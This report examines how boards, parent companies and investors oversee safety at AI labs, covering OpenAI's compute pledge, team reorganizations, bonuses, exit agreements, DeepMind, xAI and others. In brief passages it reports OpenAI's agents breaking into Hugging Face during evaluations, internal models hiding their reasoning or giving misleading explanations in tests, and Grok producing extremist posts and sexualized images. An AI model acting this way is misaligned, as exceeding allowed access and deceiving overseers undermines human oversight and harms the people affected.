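That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its promise, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024). OpenAI replied that it would, over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman then wrote that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post reproduced by NDTV. Those efforts cover much more than controlling superhuman AI, and could include filters for existing products. The original four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded, three years after disbanding the team announced with it.

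### What the board needed to measure

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get an equal amount each year or most of it in the fourth. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 million chip-hours (an invented figure), so that the pledge came to 20 million. An even schedule would provide 1.25 million a quarter. A schedule with 1 million a year for three years and 17 million in the fourth would provide only 0.25 million a quarter at first. A team receiving 0.25 million would be getting a fifth of the amount due under the even schedule but the full amount due under the other. Managers could therefore have truthfully told directors that the company was on track.

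A fixed amount also matters less as a company grows. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be less than 1% of its total three years later. A board should decide whether to protect a fixed amount or a share of the total.

| What to record | What it would have told OpenAI's directors |
|---|---|
| Total compute on the day of the promise | How much 20% was |
| An amount for each quarter | Whether a slow start broke the promise |
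| Which work counts | How much of the 20% Superalignment could expect |
| Compute used each quarter | How far the team was behind |
| Requests refused, by whom and why | That managers were turning down extra chips |

The refused requests would probably have been the earliest warning, because directors could have seen them within months even if the company had never set a schedule.

A company can collect these numbers automatically. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log the chip-hours each job uses, along with details such as who ran it and on which model. They designed the log to check whether a company had slowed its work on more capable models, but a board could use it to total the chip-hours spent on safety. Someone outside the research and safety departments should decide what counts as safety work, since managers could otherwise meet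 a target by relabeling ordinary product work.

Anthropic has published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, went to safety, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company called the estimate conservative and said some safety research depends more on experts than on chips. One week is too short to show a trend, and the 6% is not comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the compute OpenAI had secured. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such figures, which would make it harder to hide a cut.

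Directors should ask for a research spending figure that excludes the 20% extra computation OpenAI's new monitoring needs, because spending on monitoring does not fund research into controlling future models.

Headcount can mislead directors too. A team of 30 that spends two-thirds of its time preparing releases has the equivalent of ten people for everything else. The board should ask how staff divide their time, how many jobs are vacant and for how long.

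### When managers reorganize the team

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times since 2024. In October 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. According to Piedmont Exedra, former team member Rosie Campbell testified in 2026 that the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. In February 2026 OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, which was supposed to ensure that AGI benefits everyone (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026).

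In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Saachi Jain became his interim replacement, and the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* adds that Chen wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models.

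Chen's reasoning is sensible, because testers who work apart from researchers may not see a model until it is nearly finished. But the head of safety now reports to someone who must also deliver research. OpenAI faced the same criticism in 2024, when it moved Superalignment's staff into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, acknowledged at the time that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

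The change of leadership in July came at a bad time. Heidecke announced his departure the week OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that Saturday. Nothing public suggests that his departure contributed to the breach, but people can easily lose track of a warning while changing jobs or bosses.

Constantin noted in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) that nobody appears to have lost a job in the disputed change to OpenAI's Preparedness team later that month, so a headcount would not have revealed it. A director would have needed to ask whether anyone below Jain could still see the results for all the dangers together.

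A board could adopt four rules before the next reorganization:

- The safety committee must approve the appointment, dismissal and pay of the head of safety, and any change to whom that person reports.
- Managers must tell the committee before they dissolve or merge a safety team, and name someone to take over each unfinished test.
- The team's compute budget follows its work for at least a year.
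- After three months, the committee asks the former members which work has stopped.

A chief executive may refuse to listen to a head of safety the board has imposed. Letting the chief executive nominate candidates and the committee approve them would reduce that risk. The committee's approval matters most when the chief executive wants to dismiss someone from the role, and the committee should speak to the head of safety privately before it agrees.

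### Why bonuses draw effort from safety

Even a well-funded team may neglect safety if its members earn more for doing something else. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled this problem in 1991. In their model, an employee gets a salary plus a bonus of *b* for each unit of measured output, which equals effort plus random noise with variance σ². A higher bonus encourages more effort but also makes the employee's income depend more on luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for that.

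If effort *e* costs the employee *ce*²/2, the employee will choose *e* = *b*/*c*. The company and the employee together gain the value of the effort, minus its cost and the cost of the risk:

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²σ²/2

Here *r* is how strongly the employee dislikes risk. This total is largest when *b* = 1/(1 + *r*·*c*·σ²), so the best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier.

Suppose *r* and *c* both equal 1. Work on releases is easy to measure, because a model either launches on time or does not. With noise of 0.25, the best bonus rate is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Safety work is much harder to measure, because a year without accidents may result from good work or luck. With noise of 9, the best rate is 1/10, or 0.1.

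These rates work if different people do the two jobs. If one person does both and finds an hour of either equally tiring, that person earns eight times as much for an hour on releases as for an hour on safety, and will spend no time on safety. To get work on both, the company must pay the same rate for each. The employee's pay then varies with the noise in both measures, so the best common rate is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 9), or about 0.1. The company has to give up almost all of the incentive for releases to keep release work from crowding out safety.

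Separating release and safety jobs is usually better. Release managers can then have large bonuses, while safety staff get a good salary and little or no bonus. The simple formula predicts that people without a bonus will do nothing, which is wrong for researchers who chose the field because they worry about AI. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be best when people do some work willingly.

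Some executives have to be responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety is one, and so is any chief executive. A board can keep research milestones and launch dates from determining most of these executives' bonuses, and can let the safety committee reduce a bonus retroactively if an executive hid a problem or skipped a promised test.

### Shares owned by staff and directors

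Company shares tie employees' pay to the company's value, which responds quickly to revenue but may not reflect weak safety until something goes wrong. Suppose a tester owns $5 million of shares and recommends a delay that would reduce the company's value by 2%. If managers agree, the tester loses $100,000 on paper. Most colleagues lose money too, which may make the tester unpopular. Time reported that OpenAI employees with valuable shares were among those who pressed for Altman's return in 2023.

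Shares can also encourage caution. A catastrophe could make them worthless, so people who cannot sell for five years have a reason to worry about the company's future. Staff who have already sold enough to be comfortable can afford to quit or argue with their boss. A company that paid safety staff only a salary, while its other researchers became rich from shares, would also struggle to hire good safety staff.

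A company could let safety staff exchange new share awards for cash of equal value, so they would not have to choose between fair pay and independence. Executives could keep their shares but have to wait several years to sell them. Directors on the safety committee need shares least, since a fixed fee can pay for their time. Anthropic's trustees already serve without shares.

### Companies that tied pay to safety

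Microsoft linked pay to security after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts in 2023. From July 2024, security determined a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus, but much less than a third of the whole bonus, because other parts depended on financial results. For the year before, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards, so the reduction was largely symbolic.

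Boeing made a larger change to bonuses in its commercial aircraft division after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. It based 60% of the division's annual bonus score on safety and quality, whereas financial results had previously counted for 75%. Boeing also changed its chief executive that year, and regulators limited its production, so it would be hard to tell whether the bonuses caused any later improvement.

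A safety bonus can reward the wrong thing, as it did at the drilling company Transocean. Its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company still reported its best year ever for safety, based on its overall rate of incidents and their potential severity, and paid executives part of their safety bonuses. After a public outcry, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

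An AI company that paid executives for having few incidents could make the same mistake, and would give them a reason not to look for incidents. It would be safer to reward work that an auditor can check, such as finishing promised tests before a release or fixing known weaknesses on time. Even these rewards could lead people to neglect dangers they don't cover, so the bonuses should be small.

### Exit agreements

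Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or broke its terms. Kahn reported that the agreements banned them from publicly criticizing the company and even from disclosing the ban. Some of Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their equity.

Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares under the clause and was changing its paperwork. The company later told the senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless both sides had promised not to criticize each other.

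A clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it. Someone with $2 million in shares might keep quiet even if they thought the company was unlikely to take them. Owners of shares in a private company also often need its permission to sell, so the company could punish a critic by leaving them out of the next sale. The senators asked OpenAI to rule this out, and it replied only that it had never canceled vested equity.

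Directors could have found the problem by reading the standard exit agreement. A safety committee should read the current version and the rules for selling shares, and require that it approve any changes to either. It should also ask whether older terms still bind any former employees, and release those employees in writing.

The committee should have someone outside a departing employee's chain of command conduct the exit interview, ideally after the company has settled the employee's shares. The interviewer could ask whether managers changed the employee's findings, refused resources or discouraged them from raising a concern. The employee might say more in a second interview six months later, once they no longer need a reference.

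### Resignations and public dissent

Directors can easily count resignations, but interpreting them is hard because some people leave over safety, while others want to start a company or have a better offer. Fortune (2024) named eight OpenAI safety researchers and other staff who had left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike.

Comparing a safety team's departures with the company's normal turnover can help show whether they are unusual. Suppose 10% of a company's staff leave each year, and four people leave a safety team of 20. If people decided independently, the chance of losing at least four would be about 13%, so four departures could easily be bad luck. The chance of losing eight or more would be about 1 in 2,400. Colleagues often leave together, so a cluster is more likely than if they decided independently, but eight departures would still justify an investigation.

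The reasons people give for leaving matter more than how many leave. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Directors could have checked the complaint about compute against the budget.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote that both it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, but he feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company to take greater risks. A larger safety budget would not address that fear. Anthropic's board would have to consider how fast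 the company should develop new models and what it would do if a competitor refused to slow down.

Within days, Dario Amodei called on companies and governments to slow AI development, and Altman agreed. Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027 for safety reasons, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Coxon's resignation may have influenced them, but so may the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents that researchers had since uncovered.

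In November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problems were fixable and others wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some also feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

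A board should take this as good evidence that some people close to the work have serious doubts, though it is poor evidence of how common those doubts are. Two dozen people would be 12% of a safety department of 200, but only about 0.2% of a workforce of 10,000. Reporters are more likely to hear from people who are worried, while employees who own shares have a reason to stay quiet, so the number who speak to reporters could overstate or understate the concern. Another researcher claimed that worry increases with seniority, according to Fortune (2026), but that is one person's impression.

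Directors can check some of the claims much more easily than others. Sources told Axios that internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations during tests, and directors can ask for those test records and have an outside evaluator read them. They cannot use test records to check a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030, but they can ask the people who believe it which results would change their minds. The fear that executives will choose profit is also a prediction, but past release decisions and refused budget requests provide some evidence for or against it.

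To find out how widespread the doubts are, a board could commission an anonymous survey of all technical staff and repeat it every six months. An outside firm should run it and report the results by department and seniority, leaving out groups small enough to identify someone. The most useful questions would be about things people have seen for themselves:

1. In the past six months, did a manager ask you to weaken a safety finding?
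2. Did you get the computing power and time you needed to finish your tests?
3. Do you think the evidence supports releasing the company's strongest internal model?
4. If you thought the company should stop a training run, would you say so to your manager?

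## How parent companies oversee the AI labs they own

When AI is only one of a company's businesses, directors have less time to hear from safety staff because they also have to discuss advertising, warehouses or rockets. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and SpaceX owns xAI, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon develop models in-house but make most of their money from other things. The parent company sets the lab's budget and often its launch dates.

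AI brought in $2.56 billion of SpaceX's $7.81 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). If SpaceX's directors divided a four-hour meeting in proportion to revenue, AI would get about 80 minutes, which safety would share with sales, data centers and lawsuits.

A lab owned by a parent company may have no independent directors. A parent that owns all of a lab's shares chooses the lab's directors, often from among the parent's own managers. In Delaware, those directors must run the lab in the interests of the parent and its shareholders, so they would have little legal support for delaying a model against the parent's wishes. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, a form similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation, but gave up that status in 2024.

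### DeepMind's bid for independence

Before DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they tried to limit Google's power over it. The two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to 9to5Google, which relied on a magazine's anonymous source. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told the Oxford Martin School that Google's offer to create this board was a strong reason for choosing Google over other buyers. Google also promised that the technology would never have military uses, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

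The companies did not disclose who sat on the ethics board, though DeepMind's three founders were rumored to be members. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the board was independent or whether it ever met.

DeepMind's founders kept asking Google for more independence. They proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure like a nonprofit's, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*. They argued that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021, saying that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind, according to The Verge (2021), citing a Wall Street Journal report. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

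DeepMind had little to bargain with because its original owners had already sold their shares and its income did not cover its costs. In 2019 it lost about £477 million, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the technology and most of the staff.

The 2014 contract may also have been weaker than it looked. If DeepMind itself held the safety rights, Google could have told it to give them up, because Google chose its directors. The OpenAI Foundation is in a stronger position because it holds its own voting shares, and state attorneys general can object if it surrenders them. Founders who sell a lab today could ask that an outside body hold the safety rights, that the contract be public and that funding be guaranteed for several years.

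### How Google DeepMind approves models

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put the combined lab, Google DeepMind, in charge of the Gemini models. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards.

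1. Staff test the model for early signs that it is approaching one of these levels.
2. If it reaches one, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable.
3. An internal council decides whether the safety case is good enough before general release. Since September 2025, this step has also covered large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

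Two of the councils belong to the lab. In 2025, co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A third belongs to Google's trust and safety department. The framework leaves the decision to the "appropriate" body and does not specify what happens if Google's chief executive disagrees. All of these people work for the company that wants to release the model.

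The framework gives Alphabet's directors no vote and no regular report. A serious finding would most naturally go to the board's Audit and Compliance Committee, because it oversees the company's major risks, but that committee also handles the accounts, privacy and competition law.

Sergey Brin, an Alphabet director who holds a quarter of the votes, has worked on Gemini since 2023. In a 2025 memo, he urged Gemini staff to come in every weekday and suggested that working 60 hours a week was most productive. He can probably understand test results better than most directors, but he is helping to build the model and wants it built quickly.

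#### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on March 25, 2025. It published the model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests, 22 days later, on April 16. Critics complained that the card left out important details. Google published a longer report at the end of April. The company said it had tested the model before release and did not have to publish a model card sooner because this was an "experimental" version. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing, which Google denied.

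Because Google labeled the model "experimental," it could release it to the public weeks before publishing information about its dangers. The tests themselves may have been done on time, and Alphabet's directors could have asked for the results on March 24. A board can prevent such a delay in publication by requiring the company to publish its safety documents as soon as outsiders can use a model, whatever the product team calls it. Google did better that November, when it published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework in the same month as the launch.

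### Google's Pentagon contract

A parent can also sign a contract that changes how customers use the lab's models. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to news reports that Turner quotes. The contract requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. It also states that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight. But Google gets no veto over lawful government decisions, and Turner considers the statement unenforceable.

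Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had proposed a way to review such deals. A seven-person body, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to governments, would advise Google's chief scientist. The body could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI employees would reveal that they had. Turner also included a right to take a dispute to Alphabet's board, mainly so he could give it up in negotiations.

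Turner sent the proposal to the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, on April 1. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who passed him on to their subordinates. The subordinates liked the idea but told him he would not hear back for months. News of the contract came before the end of April. Turner left most private conversations out of his account, and there may have been a good reason for the delay that he did not know about.

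Hassabis has defended working with governments by arguing that the world has become more dangerous. He told an interviewer that the company's principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But Google's 2018 principles also listed weapons among the things it would not build, and in February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of a version without that list. Even if the new policy is wiser, one can reasonably conclude that the 2014 promise gave DeepMind little lasting protection.

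Google's internal reviews sometimes stop a project. In February 2026, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner also quotes. Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Directors who saw only that reason would not have learned that the review had led Google to withdraw.

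### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. xAI had bought the social network X in March 2025, so SpaceX now owned both the Grok models and the network where many people used them.

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. Three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced in early December that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, left in February, as Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports. A former employee called safety a "dead org" at xAI in an interview quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*.

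Elon Musk said that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). Engineers who feel responsible for safety may well fix problems that a specialist would miss, but they also have launch dates to meet. Without a separate safety team, no one has the specific job of raising safety objections.

xAI may have punished staff who did object. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained about safety and that the company fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned safety presentation to its leaders. No court had ruled on his claims when Bloomberg published *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). SpaceX's directors could check part of his account by asking whether the presentation took place.

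#### What went wrong with Grok

Grok had several public failures in the year before the acquisition.

- **February 2025.** An employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone to confirm the change, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).
- **May 2025.** After another unauthorized change, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had got around its review process, and promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring.
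- **July 2025.** Grok praised Hitler in posts on X after an update. xAI apologized and removed the faulty instructions.
- **December 2025 to January 2026.** Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to estimates by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit.

An internal auditor could have found the weakness behind the February and May incidents by trying to change Grok's instructions without permission. The image scandal was different because staff had foreseen it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The safety teams also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, even though the two companies were under common ownership. Users had complained since at least June about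 Grok undressing women in photos, but xAI still built its image-editing tools into X in December.

Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Grok also grew rapidly around the time of the scandal, with daily downloads of its app rising 72% between early December and early January. Musk had been promoting a new measure of success, the number of seconds people spent using Grok. Directors who saw only figures like these would have thought the product was doing well. xAI has since advertised more safety jobs.

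#### What investors learned

SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus described two planned board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. Neither had a specific duty to oversee AI safety. The prospectus assigned oversight of the most significant risks to the board and its committees, and direct responsibility for managing them to executives. This wording is standard. But the audit committee oversees legal compliance and can hire its own advisers, so it could ask whether xAI follows the safety framework that California's law requires.

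SpaceX's prospectus warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could attract regulators and damage the company's reputation. SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about sexualized images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. In a filing described by The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of the investigations. It listed AI laws in the EU, California and New York as risks too, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

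SpaceX's IPO filing left out information that investors needed to judge xAI. According to an investor group's letter quoted in Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, the filing did not mention Musk's statement in March that the lab was "being rebuilt from the foundations up".

SpaceX has since promised to aim for an independent board committee under the White House Accord. Musk, SpaceX's chairman, already knows the lab well, having spent so much time at xAI in 2025 that he sometimes slept at the office. The committee would be most useful if it could hear from safety staff without him, although his votes would still let him replace most of its members.

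### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a safety framework in February 2025. All three left release decisions to executives.

| Company | Who reviews the evidence | Who can stop a release | What the framework promises the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team | Nothing specific |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nothing specific, though a board committee oversees its responsible AI policies |
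| Amazon | The evaluation team and senior leaders | Senior leaders | Nothing specific |

An outsider cannot tell from the frameworks when a director would hear about a dangerous model. The boards may receive more information than the frameworks mention, and companies can change their procedures.

Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20%. Most companies could improve a lot by copying their peers, since one that matched the best of them on each point would have scored 75%. Microsoft scored 25% on the criterion of having an executive responsible for risk, because it mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. Meta, Amazon, xAI and Google DeepMind scored zero on that criterion.

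**Meta.** The company's framework requires it to stop developing a model that poses a "critical" risk and not to release one that poses a "high" risk. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company, so a leadership team could hardly hold back a model he wanted to release. Meta has experience with a board committee that he cannot easily overrule. After Facebook's privacy scandals, a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required an independent privacy committee whose members could be removed only by a supermajority of the board. It also required Zuckerberg to certify compliance regularly, with penalties for false statements. Meta could use the same rules for the safety committee it promised under the accord.

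Microsoft's executives must decide whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and the company promises to pause if it cannot reduce a risk enough. But in late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. When The New York Times asked about this in 2024, a spokesman denied it, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests afterwards. A joint board can't stop a test it doesn't know about, so engineers should have to see its approval before they switch on a new model.

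If a model crosses a danger threshold, Amazon requires the evaluators to report it to the senior vice president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. This list is sensible because two of the three recipients do not depend on the model's success. Amazon could also send the same report to a board committee with no extra work.

Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code, with its rules on board oversight, but not the White House Accord. Meta did the opposite.

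None of the twelve frameworks in the study came from a Chinese company, which makes it harder to judge a parent such as Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers and affiliates, can nominate most of the company's directors, so managers have more influence over who supervises them than in an ordinary listed company. Alibaba also lets people download many of its models and cannot recall them afterward, so its directors would need to hear about any danger before release.

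### The advantages and drawbacks of having a parent

A rich parent company can absorb the cost of a delay. Alphabet made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, so a delay that cost it $1 billion would reduce a year's profit by less than 1%. The same delay could be much more dangerous for a lab that has to raise money every few months. Large parents also have lawyers, security staff and internal auditors who already know how to investigate an uncooperative department.

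But a parent company that can afford a delay may not want one. Google needs Gemini to protect its search business, and SpaceX had told investors to expect rapid growth in AI. A parent's other products can also give many more people access to a model at once, as happened when xAI added image editing to X.

Safety concerns also have to pass through more people to reach a parent company's board. In the earlier example, 41% of serious concerns reached the board. If they also had to go through the parent's chief executive and its head of risk, 26% would reach the parent's board. A direct line from the lab's safety team to that board would therefore help more than it would at an independent company.

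Outsiders also usually see less of a lab that has a parent company. Alphabet's accounts combine much of Google DeepMind's spending with other shared costs, so investors cannot tell how much the lab spends or how much of that goes to safety, although Alphabet's directors can ask.

### Signs that a parent's oversight is real

An investor or a new director could look for evidence such as this:

- The head of safety at the lab meets the parent's board committee several times a year, without the lab's chief executive or anyone from the product division.
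- The committee received the test results before the launch, and the dates on the documents prove it.
- The parent has delayed a model or turned down a contract because of the lab's advice, and the minutes record that as the reason.
- Sales staff cannot agree to weaken a model's safeguards for a large customer without approval from someone outside sales.
- The parent's internal auditors have examined the lab in the past year and checked that it fixed what they found.
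- Safety staff at the lab and at the parent's other businesses know whom to call, and have tested the arrangement with a practice alarm.

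## What investors can do, and what they have done

Outside investors usually own too little of an AI lab to run it as a parent company would. They have the most influence before they invest, while the lab still wants their money. After that they depend on contracts, board seats, votes, lawsuits and the threat to sell.

| Lever | What it can reveal about safety work | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
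| Questions before investing | Incidents, delays and test results that the company will share in confidence | A company that needs the money may fix a problem to get it |
| Contract terms | Which promises the company refuses to make | Anything both sides agree to |
| Information rights | Usually accounts and budgets, and safety findings only if the contract covers them | Nothing directly |
| Board observer | Board papers and discussions | Little, though an observer can ask questions |
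| Board seat | The same, plus answers from managers | One vote among several |
| Votes and shareholder proposals | Whether other owners share a concern | The directors, unless someone else controls their election |
| Lawsuits | Internal records, if the case gets far enough | Compensation, new committees, new procedures |
| Selling | How much other investors care | The share price, if enough people sell |

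### Before and after investing

An investor considering a $5 billion stake can ask for information the public never sees, such as a dated log of the company's last serious incident. The investor could also ask whether any contract lets a business partner use a model before its safety review ends, a question that would have been highly relevant to OpenAI in 2022. But investors have recently competed for stakes in the leading labs, so a lab that dislikes such questions can often raise money from an investor who asks fewer.

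OpenAI's early contracts with investors protected the company by putting its mission ahead of profit and warning that it would be wise to think of an investment as something like a donation. An investor worried about safety could ask for different terms, such as being told of any severe incident within three days, or paying in installments as the company meets security standards. No frontier developer is publicly known to have accepted such terms, though these contracts are rarely public.

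Large investors do get information from labs. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, gave the cloud companies some consultation rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. However, a lab has good reason to keep test results from an investor that builds rival models. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, US rules also generally stop it from telling selected shareholders anything likely to move the price, unless they agree to keep it confidential.

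A director nominated by an investor owes loyalty to the company, not to the investor. Antitrust law also limits investors' ability to place people on the boards of competing companies, and several of the largest investors own stakes in more than one lab.

The clearest known case of someone paying for influence over safety involved a donor. In 2017 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said openly that it wanted to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it the same year.

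No major commercial investor is publicly known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic to delay a model or spend more on safety. Some may have done so privately.

### Microsoft's joint review board with OpenAI

Microsoft has had a more formal role in safety than any other large investor. It set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI, which was supposed to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023 and owned about 27% of the company after the 2025 restructuring.

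Microsoft bypassed this board when it tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022. It ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If that is right, Microsoft skipped the review process that is the best-known example of an investor helping to review a lab's models.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the incident in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the model was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her point applies to any joint review, because engineers who skip the review for a harmless model will find it easier to skip it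 for a dangerous one.

A joint board can still be useful, because a large customer's engineers may notice problems the lab missed. It would work better if the lab's own safety committee automatically heard about every model that skipped the review.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic but have little formal say in how it is run. Court filings that became public in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of the company and could not own more than 15%. They also showed that Google had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon also held a minority stake without a board seat.

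Both companies have more practical influence as suppliers than as investors, because Anthropic trains its models on their chips. They earn money from both the chips and their shares, so a long pause in training would cost them money on both. Neither is publicly known to have pressed Anthropic to speed up or slow down. Limited voting rights make it harder for an investor to hurry Anthropic, but also to make it do more testing.

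### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

Investors had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023 and no vote on who joined it. The six directors were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

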